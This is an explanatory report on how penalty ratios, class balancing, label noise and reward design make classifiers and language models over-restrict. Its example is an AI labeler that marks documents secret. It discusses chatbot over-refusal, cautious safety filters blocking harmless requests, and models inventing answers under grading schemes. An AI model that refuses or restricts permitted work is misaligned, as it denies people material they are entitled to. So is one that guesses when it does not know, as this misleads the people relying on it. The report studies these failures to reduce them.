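If someone applies the 0.01 threshold to the weighted scores, the labeler restricts all 10,000 documents, because every group scores above 0.01. At a ratio of 99, the total penalty is then 9,800 units instead of 2,050. The penalty ratio has been applied twice, so the labeler behaves as if a missed secret were 99 × 99 = 9,801 times as bad as an over-labeled document. This is over-caution in the strict sense, because nobody chose that ratio. The mistake is easy to make when a vendor trains the classifier and a customer sets the threshold, since each may think it is responsible for applying the penalty.

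Designers can make the same mistake without intending any penalty in training. Sensitive documents are usually rare, so many practitioners balance the training data to make half of the examples sensitive. They may discard harmless examples (undersampling), duplicate sensitive ones (oversampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by mixing the features of a rare example with those of a similar one. In the 10,000 documents, harmless ones outnumber sensitive ones by 49 to 1, so simple undersampling or duplication multiplies the labeler's estimated odds that a document is sensitive by 49. At a threshold of 0.5, the effective penalty ratio is then 49, which comes from the base rate, not the harm of a leak. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raises the effective ratio to 49 × 99, or 4,851, and the labeler restricts everything.

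Elkan proved the general formula for converting scores from one base rate to another, assuming that only the base rate differs. A designer who knows the factor by which the change multiplied the odds can undo it by dividing the odds by that factor. Piccininni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Random Resampling Techniques for Class Imbalance*, propose such a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. Elkan recommended the simpler approach of training on the data as they are and applying the costs when making the decision. Provost (2001) complained in a message to a data-mining newsletter, *Provost on dealing with the case when one class is rare*, that researchers were changing the mix of classes in their experiments without recalculating the threshold.

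### What balancing does to real models

Practitioners balance their data because a model trained on rare events can look useless. If 1 percent of patients have a disease and the threshold is 0.5, the model may flag nobody. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested whether balancing helps or only has the same effect as lowering the threshold. They simulated 24 situations 2,000 times each, with events in 30, 10 or 1 percent of cases, and estimated probabilities with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

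Balancing inflated the models' scores by almost exactly the amount the algebra predicts, but did not make the models better at ranking cases with the event above those without it. When events occurred in 1 percent of cases, balancing should have multiplied the odds by 99, and the median model's odds were at least 90 times too high. When they occurred in 10 percent, the predicted factor was 9 and the measured factor was at least 8. Models trained on the original data had nearly correct scores on average.

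The team also built models to diagnose ovarian tumors in 3,369 women, about 20 percent of whom had a malignant one. At a threshold of 0.5, a model trained on the original data caught about 30 percent of the malignant tumors. This rose to between 69 and 75 percent when the team either lowered that model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumors in the training data, or balanced the data and kept the threshold at 0.5. The two methods produced similar numbers of false alarms. A doctor who mistook the balanced models' scores for real probabilities and used a threshold of 0.3 or more would have done worse than by treating nobody, if unnecessary treatments are given the weight that threshold implies.

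The result also holds for methods other than logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested six learning algorithms and found that models trained on uncorrected data were always at least as well calibrated as those trained on corrected data. The strongest evidence from real data is Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues' *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which covers ten medical datasets and more than 600,000 patients. In a task where 4 percent of people had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left one model's ranking unchanged but raised its predicted odds about 25-fold, close to the 24-fold increase expected from the algebra.

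The one partial exception was a model that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling improved its ranking slightly but made its probabilities much less accurate.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed the literature on SMOTE and found the case for it weakest where a strong learning algorithm is available. In their own tests, tuning the threshold on unaltered data balanced the two kinds of error better than SMOTE. None of the 71 empirical studies in their collection reported a measure of calibration. This helps explain why the practice survived, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves ranking measures unchanged. Balancing has some support from Kovács's 2019 benchmark, which they also review. In it, SMOTE improved average ranking for four simpler algorithms on 104 datasets, but was not compared with a tuned threshold.

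Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, react less predictably. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that weighting the rare class barely changed their calibration. But in four of the five datasets, the common class was at most slightly more than three times as large as the rare one, so the weights were small. Liu's finding means the exact multiplication by 99 may not hold for tree ensembles, but it isn't a reason to expect weights that large to be harmless.

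Liu's largest effect came from a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, where undersampling raised the average gap between scores and observed frequencies from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of the increase to the small training set of about 50 examples, because another model trained on a sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having few examples from that of a false base rate. The false base rate alone could produce a gap this large, since a model that learned nothing else would score every case at about 0.5 and have a gap of nearly 0.49.

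All of this evidence comes from tables of measurements, mostly medical. The algebra is the same for any kind of data, so balanced training should also inflate a document classifier's scores, but the size of the effect may differ for a large text model.

### Testing whether scores are honest

A reliability diagram is the easiest way to check calibration. Testers sort documents into bands by score and, for each band, plot the average score against the share that turned out to be sensitive. Well-calibrated scores lie along the diagonal. For the classifier with weights of 99, the middle group would appear at a score of 0.805 and an observed share of 0.04, far below the diagonal.

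The Brier score measures the overall accuracy of a classifier's scores. It is the average squared difference between each document's score and the truth (1 if sensitive, 0 if harmless), so lower is better. The calibrated scores for the 10,000 documents have a Brier score of about 0.011. The weighted scores have a Brier score of 0.082, which is worse than the 0.020 that a classifier would get by giving every document a score of 0.02. The Brier score also depends on how well the scores separate sensitive documents from harmless ones, so it does not measure calibration alone.

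If the scores are wrong, developers can often fix them by recalibration, which learns a correction from documents left out of training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts old scores into new ones. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps, which can take any shape as long as a higher old score never gets a lower new one. In Liu's tests, both methods brought the average calibration error of models trained with SMOTE below that of models trained on the original data. The simple division of odds did not work for SMOTE, because artificial examples change what sensitive cases look like as well as how common they are.

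Van den Goorbergh and colleagues corrected their models by multiplying all the odds by one factor, but Carriero and colleagues found cases that recalibration could not fully fix. Training on the original data avoids this problem. If balancing the data has not improved the ranking, balancing and then recalibrating has no benefit.

### Low thresholds need the most accurate scores

An error in a score changes a decision only if it moves the document across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to a model that acts automatically above 0.8. A labeler with a threshold of 0.01 can make large errors among high scores without changing any labels, but small errors can easily change them near 0.01, where most of its documents may be.

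If the classifier gives the bottom group a score of 0.011 instead of 0.00114, the absolute error is less than one percentage point, and the Brier score rises only from 0.0108 to 0.0109. But 0.011 is above the threshold, so the labeler restricts 8,750 more documents, and the number of over-labeled documents rises from 1,060 to 9,800. A reliability diagram with ten equal bands might not show the error either, because every score below 0.1 falls into the first band, so testers need narrow bands around the threshold.

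Reviewers also need many labeled documents, because secrets are rare at low scores. If they read 300 random documents from the bottom group and find nothing sensitive, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent are, because a 1 percent rate would produce a clean sample only about one time in twenty. For the same confidence that the rate is below a threshold of 0.001, they would need about 3,000 documents with no secrets. The bottom group contains about one secret per 875 documents, so a sample that size would probably include three or four. It could not show reliably whether the true rate was just above or just below 0.001, which determines whether all 8,750 documents are restricted. A few labeling mistakes could also outnumber the real secrets in the sample.

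Medical studies have the same difficulty with much more common events. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* tested its models on a group of patients in which only 13 died. One model predicted 85 percent of the deaths and another 77 percent, a difference of one patient. The models overestimated risk after aggressive balancing, and according to the paper, omitting or reducing the balancing improved the results.

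A higher penalty ratio therefore lowers the threshold and makes it harder to know whether the scores near it are right. Rounding scores upward as a safety margin repeats the double counting in a milder form, because *R* already includes the extra harm of a missed secret.

### When should a person decide?

Referral to a human reviewer gives the labeler a third choice. Suppose the reviewer is always right and each review carries a penalty of 0.2, one fifth of the penalty for over-labeling a document. The labeler should refer a document when both automatic decisions have an expected penalty above 0.2. If the penalty for under-labeling is 99 times the penalty for over-labeling, leaving a document open has an expected penalty of 99*p*, where *p* is the probability that the document is sensitive. This exceeds 0.2 when *p* is above about 0.002. Restricting the document has an expected penalty of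 1 − *p*, which exceeds 0.2 when *p* is below 0.8. The labeler should therefore refer documents with *p* between about 0.002 and 0.8.

C. K. Chow, a pattern-recognition researcher at IBM, published the referral rule for equal error costs in 1970. With the same review cost and a penalty ratio of 1, the classifier would refer documents with scores from 0.2 to 0.8. Raising the ratio to 99 lowers the bottom of that range about a hundredfold, to about 0.002, and leaves the top unchanged. A high penalty for missed secrets therefore mostly adds reviews of documents that are very unlikely to be sensitive.

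For the 10,000 documents, the labeler would refer the top two groups to reviewers and leave the bottom group open. Reviewers would read 1,250 documents, and no harmless document would stay restricted. The reviews would add 250 units to the total penalty, and the ten secrets missed in the bottom group would add 990. The total would be 1,240 units, compared with 2,050 without reviewers.

Referral needs calibrated scores as much as automatic labeling does. With the earlier weighted scores and the same two limits, the labeler would automatically restrict the top two groups, which both score above 0.8, and refer the bottom one. Reviewers would have to read 8,750 documents to find ten secrets, while 1,060 harmless documents stayed restricted without human review. *ConfTriage* (2026), which applies referral to possible lung cancers, proves that a policy's extra errors depend on how far its probabilities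 are from the truth and how often it disagrees with the ideal policy about which cases to refer. The proof focuses on equal penalties for both kinds of error, but at a penalty ratio of 99, a mistake at the lower limit can add a much larger penalty.

Some argue that exact probabilities are unobtainable. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and instead searches for two limits that keep each kind of error within a chosen bound. This helps when people can't agree on *R*. The chosen bounds still imply how many over-labeled documents an agency would accept to avoid one missed secret, and the agency should work out that number before adopting them.

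Reviewers may also lack time for every document that the rule sends them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) studies this problem in an environmental warning system on the Columbia River, counting a missed warning as a loss of 100 units, a false alarm as 3 and an expert review as 1. With those values, experts should see every case with a probability between 0.01 and about 0.67, but the workload limit may not allow it. In the document example, reviewing a document in the top group reduces the loss by only 0.2 units on average, because most of those documents should stay restricted. Reviewing one in the middle group reduces it by 0.76, because the review usually frees a harmless document. When review time is scarce, reviewers should therefore start with the documents that score 0.04, even though those that score 0.6 may seem the most uncertain.

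These results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers are always right. Oard and colleagues drop it by adding the expected cost of reviewers' mistakes to the cost of review. Suppose reviewers miss one secret in twenty and needlessly restrict one harmless document in ten. At a ratio of 99, the range of probabilities for referral shrinks from 0.002–0.8 to about 0.003–0.12. The top group should now stay restricted without review, at a cost of 100 units. Reviewing it would cost about 800, because reviewers would wrongly release seven or eight of its 150 secrets. The middle group should still go to reviewers.

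Reviewers' error rates are hard to measure in advance. Oard and colleagues cite work by Roegiest and Cormack showing that people judge the same document differently depending on how many relevant documents they see around it. A reviewer who performs well on a test with equal numbers of sensitive and harmless documents may therefore do worse on a queue where 24 of every 25 documents are harmless.

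## How does a penalty in a reward function make a language model refuse or restrict too much?

A language model that answers "Secret" or "open" has no threshold to adjust. Developers who want it to treat a missed secret as far worse than an over-labeled document can instead build the penalty ratio into its training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward function scores each one, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A labeler trained this way can come close to following the threshold rule, but it can also restrict documents that are certainly harmless, depending on how it behaved before training and how strongly the rewards change its behavior.

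### From penalties to probabilities

Suppose the reward function gives a labeler 0 for a correct label, −1 for over-labeling and −*R* for a missed secret. Restricting a document with a probability *p* of being sensitive avoids an average penalty of *Rp* and incurs one of 1 − *p*, so its advantage over leaving the document open is

*D* = *Rp* − (1 − *p*).

*D* is zero at the threshold 1/(1 + *R*). If only the reward mattered, the best model would always restrict above this threshold and never below it.

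Developers rarely use the reward alone, because training on a score can damage abilities that the score does not measure. They usually subtract a second penalty for straying from the starting model. Let *q* be the probability that the trained model restricts the document, and *q*₀ the probability that the starting model does. The usual measure of distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two possible answers is

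*q* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. Training then tries to maximize the average reward minus *b* times this divergence, where *b* is the strength of the second penalty. At the maximum, a tiny increase in *q* gains as much reward as it loses in divergence, so

*D* = *b* [ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − ln(*q*₀/(1 − *q*₀))].

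Rearranging gives the odds that the trained model restricts the document:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *q*₀/(1 − *q*₀) × exp(*D*/*b*),

where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of restricting by exp(*D*/*b*). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the general version, which covers any number of possible answers. The result is older than language models. Physicists know its form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to the 2000s, adding that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

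Take a penalty ratio of 99, a *b* of 0.5 and a starting model that restricts one document in ten, which is odds of 1 to 9:

| Chance that the document is sensitive | *D* | Odds multiplied by | How often the trained model restricts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.03 | 2 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.04 | 3 | 403 | 98% |

When the chance that a document is sensitive rises from 2 to 4 percent, the model goes from restricting it less than half the time to almost always. At 4 percent, the model answers "Secret" with a probability of 0.98. An auditor who mistook that probability for a calibrated score would conclude that these documents are almost certainly sensitive, when only one in 25 is. Someone who sees only the label learns even less, because a document with a 4 percent chance of being sensitive gets the same label as one with a 60 percent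 chance.

At a ratio of 99, the labeler should restrict a document with a 4 percent chance of being sensitive, so restricting one is not over-caution in itself. On the 10,000 documents from the previous section, the trained model would over-label about 1,200 and miss about 11 secrets, for a total penalty of roughly 2,260 units, compared with 2,050 for the exact threshold rule. Most of the difference comes from about 160 nearly harmless documents that the model restricts because its answers are partly random. The same randomness means the model may label a document with a 2 percent chance of being sensitive as Secret on one reading and open on the next.

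The starting model can cause much more over-caution. Suppose earlier safety training has made it restrict nine in ten documents that mention weapons before the labeling training begins. For such a document with no chance of being sensitive, the labeling training multiplies the 9 to 1 odds of restriction by 0.14, and the model still restricts it 55 percent of the time. Leaving a harmless document open earns only one unit more reward than restricting it, which is too little to overcome the effect of the earlier training at this value of *b*. No penalty ratio justifies restricting documents that are certainly harmless, so this is over-caution in the strict sense.

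The absolute size of the penalties also affects how often the model restricts, even though a threshold depends only on their ratio. Doubling both penalties in the reward function has the same effect as halving *b*. At a 2 percent chance of sensitivity, the model would restrict 86 percent of the time instead of 45 percent. Two developers who agree that a missed secret is 99 times as bad as an over-labeled document could therefore build labelers that behave very differently.

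### When a model stops trying "open"

The formula describes the best possible result, which real training may never reach because the model learns by trial. One common method samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) used this method with eight answers per prompt to train a small model for safety. If a labeler answers "Secret" all eight times for a harmless document, every answer loses one point. No answer scores above the average, so the reward does not change the labeler's behavior. A labeler that restricts a document 98 percent of the time will restrict it in all eight answers about 85 percent of the time.

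The risk is probably greatest early in training. Before a labeler can tell documents apart, every document effectively has the same chance of being sensitive, which is the base rate. If 2 percent of the collection is sensitive and the penalty ratio is 99, restricting is the better answer on average, so the labeler first learns to restrict everything. With a *b* of 0.5, it would settle at restricting about 45 percent of the time and would still choose "open" often enough to learn which documents are safe. With a *b* of 0.1, it would restrict 99.96 percent of the time, and only about one group in 300 would contain an "open", leaving very few chances to learn when "open" was right.

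*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the objective itself. Maximizing expected reward pushes a model toward a single outcome, and the penalty for straying only counteracts this, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. Some set it very low, including Kim and Kumar, who used a strength of 0.001 with rewards of around 1. If the formula applied directly to their training, a reward difference of just 0.01 would multiply the model's odds of giving the higher-reward response over the other by about 22,000.

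As another safeguard, Kim and Kumar mixed harmless prompts into the training and rewarded helpful answers to them, to keep the model from collapsing into strict refusals. Developers of a labeler also have a simpler option. Because there are only a few possible labels, they can calculate the reward for each one and adjust the model accordingly, without waiting for it to output "open". This works only on documents whose correct label they already know.

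### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

The best-studied example is over-refusal, in which a chatbot declines a request it could safely answer. Kim and Kumar report that safety training often makes models refuse more harmless prompts as they get better at refusing harmful ones. A reward function that penalizes dangerous answers heavily and needless refusals only slightly is asymmetric in the same way as one that penalizes missed secrets far more than over-labeling.

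Researchers measure over-refusal with requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Two early collections of these requests, XSTest and OR-Bench, became the standard tests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. It classified each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counted both kinds of refusal as errors.

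*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, 5,914 of them harmless, and found that the models had little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal tests. The study counted a refusal only if two AI judges agreed on it, and it recorded blocks by providers' safety filters separately. The result therefore covers only the models themselves, and a customer using the finished product might see more refusals.

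Low refusal rates on familiar tests may also overstate progress, because developers have had years to train against prompts of this kind. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio input and found much higher rates. On queries chosen to seem harmful, Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2 percent, Qwen3-Omni 48.8 percent and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4 percent. Every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background. If labelers respond to context in the same way, a labeler that sees only one paragraph of a file may restrict that paragraph more than necessary.

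The AI company Anthropic also reports low over-refusal in its recent models. In June 2026 it described the rate for Claude Fable 5, a general-release version of its most capable model at the time, as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, found that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It responded safely to 94.7 percent of clearly harmful requests, slightly below the 97.1 percent for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Adding the instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer website raised the figure for Fable 5.1 to 99.5 percent. An agency's written instructions to a labeler may likewise affect the labeler's behavior as much as a round of training.

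The trade-off is clearer in a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor on programming tasks related to cybersecurity, but it also refused more harmless ones. A better model can reduce both errors at once. Because one error fell and the other rose here, the developer may have done little more than make the model refuse more readily.

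Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help them handle ambiguous requests. Kim and Kumar tested four openly available models and concluded that the reasoning was often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have reached anyway. The models seldom explored a dangerous reading of a prompt and then recovered to a safe answer. Kim and Kumar's own model, which they rewarded separately for its reasoning and its answer, had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of its size and type. A labeler may likewise give reasons for a Secret mark that did not influence its choice.

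### Filters tuned to be cautious

Fable 5 itself rarely refuses harmless requests, but its users still run into needless blocks because separate classifiers check their requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, published at the launch in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request that the classifiers flag as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the user is told when this happens. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would flag some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

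That average doesn't show how much the results differ between subjects. Anthropic had arranged for the weaker model to answer most questions on biology and chemistry, whatever their purpose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found the weaker model taking over on roughly 8 percent of tasks in a general index of useful work, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Similarly, a labeler could over-label few documents overall while restricting almost everything on one subject, so testers need a separate error rate for each subject.

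Passing a request to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it, so a filter that does this should be more cautious. Suppose the penalty is 99 for missing a harmful request and 1 for refusing a harmless one. If the penalty for sending a harmless request to the weaker model is only 0.2, the penalty ratio rises from 99 to 495, and the best threshold for flagging falls from 0.01 to about 0.002. The filter should then flag more harmless requests than before. Similarly, a labeler that restricts single paragraphs may be right to make more needless restrictions than one that restricts whole documents, because each restriction does less harm.

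Anthropic said that the safeguards at launch were stricter than would be ideal and that it had accepted overly broad ones to release the model sooner. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut is not a measure of how much of the original blocking was over-caution, because Anthropic may have raised a threshold that was too low, improved the classifiers so that they needed less margin, or accepted more risk.

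Anthropic's other changes increased false flags in some cases and reduced blocking in others. Anthropic acknowledged that a classifier it added when it restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. For Fable 5.1 in September, the company chose a "wider safety margin" because the new model had stronger cybersecurity skills. A more capable model can do more harm if a malicious request gets through, so a higher penalty ratio and a lower threshold are a reasonable response. In a sample of ordinary traffic, the new filters nevertheless blocked significantly less defensive programming work than Fable 5's, though still more than those of Opus 5, another current model. The version released in November also has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

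### Rewarding something better than a refusal

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by giving the model a third choice besides complying or refusing outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Its earlier training taught models to do one or the other, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method bases the reward on the answer instead. One grader scores the answer's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A refusal can score well for helpfulness if it gives a reason and offers a useful alternative.

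Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness, a general answer without dangerous details scores 0.6, and a bare refusal scores 0.1. A severe violation reduces the reward to 0. If the full answer has a probability *v* of containing one, its average reward is 1 − *v*. If the general answer is certainly safe, it always earns 0.6, so it is the best choice when *v* exceeds 0.4. The bare refusal is never the best choice.

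The reward penalizes violations only mildly. A severe violation earns 0 and a bare refusal earns 0.1, so a model that could choose only between a full answer and a bare refusal should answer fully unless *v* exceeded 0.9. The scheme is safe because the model can also give a general answer. A labeler that could answer only "Secret" or "open" would lack this middle choice. If its reward were a simple product of safety and usefulness, a serious leak and a pointless restriction would both earn almost nothing, which implies a penalty ratio near 1. An agency that wanted a ratio of 99 would have to make the reward for a leak strongly negative, which would bring back the problems of a large penalty.

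Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. They sorted about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning the request could serve either purpose. The model with the new training was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts and rated 90 percent of the newly trained model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the newly trained model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

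This improvement may come more from better refusals than from fewer refusals. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, which a model should usually refuse, but only slightly for benign ones. A bare refusal scored 1 point, a refusal with safety information 2, and a refusal with concrete alternatives 3, so a model could gain two points on a prompt and still refuse it. A test on 620 biology prompts is more relevant to over-refusal because it deliberately included harmless prompts that looked risky. The new training raised helpfulness on that test by about half a point with no loss of safety, but that average also covers the dangerous prompts.

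Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. On the biology prompts, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the method may explain only part of the gap. Grading violations by severity would still make sense for a labeler, since marking a Top Secret document Secret usually does less harm than leaving it unrestricted.

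OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still used safe completions as a main heading for its safety tests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) recounts how other researchers have also moved from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without moving the boundary between answering and refusing. Similarly, a labeler that gave a reason for each restriction would be more useful to readers, but it would over-label just as many documents.

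### When grading punishes caution

Language models also make the opposite mistake, inventing an answer instead of admitting that they do not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that grading is a major reason for such mistakes. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model that developers optimize for such tests scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

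Their proposed remedy is the threshold rule in reverse. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right would lose an average of one point by answering, so it should abstain. With a 95 percent chance, it would gain an average of half a point.

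The scoring determines what a model should do when it is unsure. Tests that give no credit for abstaining lead models to guess, and a reward function that barely penalizes restriction leads them to assign Secret labels. The same kind of model can be overconfident about facts and over-cautious about danger, so over-refusal doesn't prove that language models are cautious by nature.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" and found that it directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and invented answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Instructions can also affect how often a model abstains. In a small test described in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling two older models,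 GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to abstain when they lacked evidence eliminated their invented answers, but they also declined to answer 10 percent of the questions they could have answered.

The trade-off persists in much newer models. In Anthropic's tests of factual recall, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. An agency must make the same judgment when it sets a penalty ratio.

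Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the penalty so that a model can adjust to it. A single model could then do well at many penalties, but without a stated penalty it has to guess what the examiner wants. An agency could do the same for labelers by writing in the instructions that a missed secret counts as 99 times as bad as an over-labeled document, and could change the number for a different collection without retraining anything. Testers could run the same documents at stated ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 and check whether the errors shift as the threshold rule predicts.

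Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models adjust correctly to stated penalties, and their examples involve confidence levels between 50 and 90 percent. A secrecy labeler would have to make a much finer distinction, between a 1 percent chance and a 0.1 percent chance. The model may also apply the penalty twice if a developer has trained it with a penalty ratio of 99 and the agency then instructs it to weigh missed secrets 99 times as heavily. A classifier does the same when someone combines weighted training with a low threshold.

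### How far a refusal resembles a wrong label

A user whose request is refused normally knows it, and can rephrase, complain or try another company's model. But someone who never sees a document because a labeler wrongly restricted it may not know it exists. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a similar problem at launch, when a safeguard handed some requests about developing AI to a weaker model without telling the user. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic made the switch visible and began giving reasons for flagged API requests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

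In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards would catch more harmless requests until the classifiers improved. Hidden safeguards are harder to work around, so Anthropic could target them narrowly and make very few false positives. The company still called its original choice to hide the safeguards the wrong trade-off, and it told users how to report mistaken flags. A secrecy labeler faces a similar conflict, because a detailed public reason for restricting a document could reveal part of the secret.

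AI companies also have a commercial reason to reduce over-refusal, since frustrated customers can leave. An agency that over-labels a document usually faces no consequences, as Lin argued about officials. Current chatbots have low over-refusal rates partly because users complained and developers measured the problem for years, so these rates are weak evidence that a labeler built from the same model would rarely over-label. They do show that developers can train a model not to restrict material that merely sounds dangerous, if they have enough examples of it.

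Those examples are harder to find for secrecy. Most people can see that a question about a frozen computer program is harmless. Whether a paragraph about a radar is secret may depend on a classification guide, on what the government has already released, or on another document that the labeler has never read. A developer who wanted to train against over-labeling would need many documents that look sensitive but that someone has reliably judged harmless. Fine-tuning on diplomatic cables that officials have already marked does not meet that need, because some of the markings may be unnecessary.

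In the safe-completions experiments, the prompts closest to the subject of secrecy are those about private or sensitive information, where a model must not help someone find or disclose another person's data. Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made safe answers more helpful in this category, as in the others. But deciding whether to help with a request is a different task from labeling a document, so the helpfulness of safe answers is weak evidence of how often a model would mark a harmless document Secret.

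A labeler's error rate at a single level can mislead about whether it is too cautious. Top Secret is the highest level, so any error on a Top Secret document gives it too low a label, just as any error on a public document gives it too high a label. Gelbard and Hamilton's best model gave nearly 30 percent of Top Secret documents a lower label, but that result alone doesn't show that the model was not cautious enough. To find out whether a labeler more often labels too high or too low, testers need to count errors in both directions at every level and weight them by how common each level is in the collection where the labeler will work.

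## What do classifiers learn from records that people over-marked?

A classifier trained on government records learns to predict which documents officials marked. If officials marked some harmless ones, its scores will be too high even when the training goes perfectly, and a labeler that applies a low threshold to those scores can restrict far more documents than the officials did.

### A few needless marks raise every score

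Suppose officials mark every sensitive document Secret and also mark a share *n* of the harmless ones. A document with a probability *p* of being sensitive then carries a mark with probability

*p* + *n*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that the record is sensitive, and the second is the chance that it is harmless but marked needlessly. A classifier that fits the marks well learns the sum of the two instead of *p*. Researchers call mistaken training labels "label noise."

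If *n* is 0.05, even a certainly harmless document scores 0.05. At a penalty ratio of 99, the threshold is 0.01, so the labeler restricts everything. In the earlier collection of 10,000 documents, the scores of the three groups rise from 0.6, 0.04 and 0.00114 to 0.62, 0.088 and 0.051. The total penalty rises from 2,050 units to 9,800 because the labeler over-labels all 9,800 harmless documents, after learning from officials who needlessly marked 490 of them.

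A rate of 5 percent is plausible. Those 490 needless marks, added to the 200 correct ones, would make up about 71 percent of all Secret marks, which is within the range of insiders' estimates for the American government. If only half of the marks were needless, *n* would be about 0.02, still twice the threshold. If one mark in ten were needless, *n* would be about 0.002, and the labeler would make the same decisions as with perfect labels.

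The same noise hardly matters at a threshold of 0.5, where the labeler would restrict documents with a *p* above 0.47 instead of 0.5. Officials also leave some sensitive documents unmarked, which lowers the scores, but this has little effect at the bottom of the scale because nearly all the documents there are harmless. If officials missed a tenth of sensitive documents, the middle group's score would fall only from 0.088 to 0.084.

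An ordinary calibration test would not reveal the problem, because it would compare the scores with the official marks. About 5 percent of the documents scoring 0.05 would carry a mark, so testers would conclude that the scores were accurate.

Developers who knew *n* could correct for it by raising the threshold to 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0595. The bottom group, at 0.051, would stay open. But the correction leaves little room for error in *n*. If *n* were actually 0.06 rather than 0.05, the bottom group would score 0.061 and the labeler would again restrict everything.

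### When the needless marks cluster

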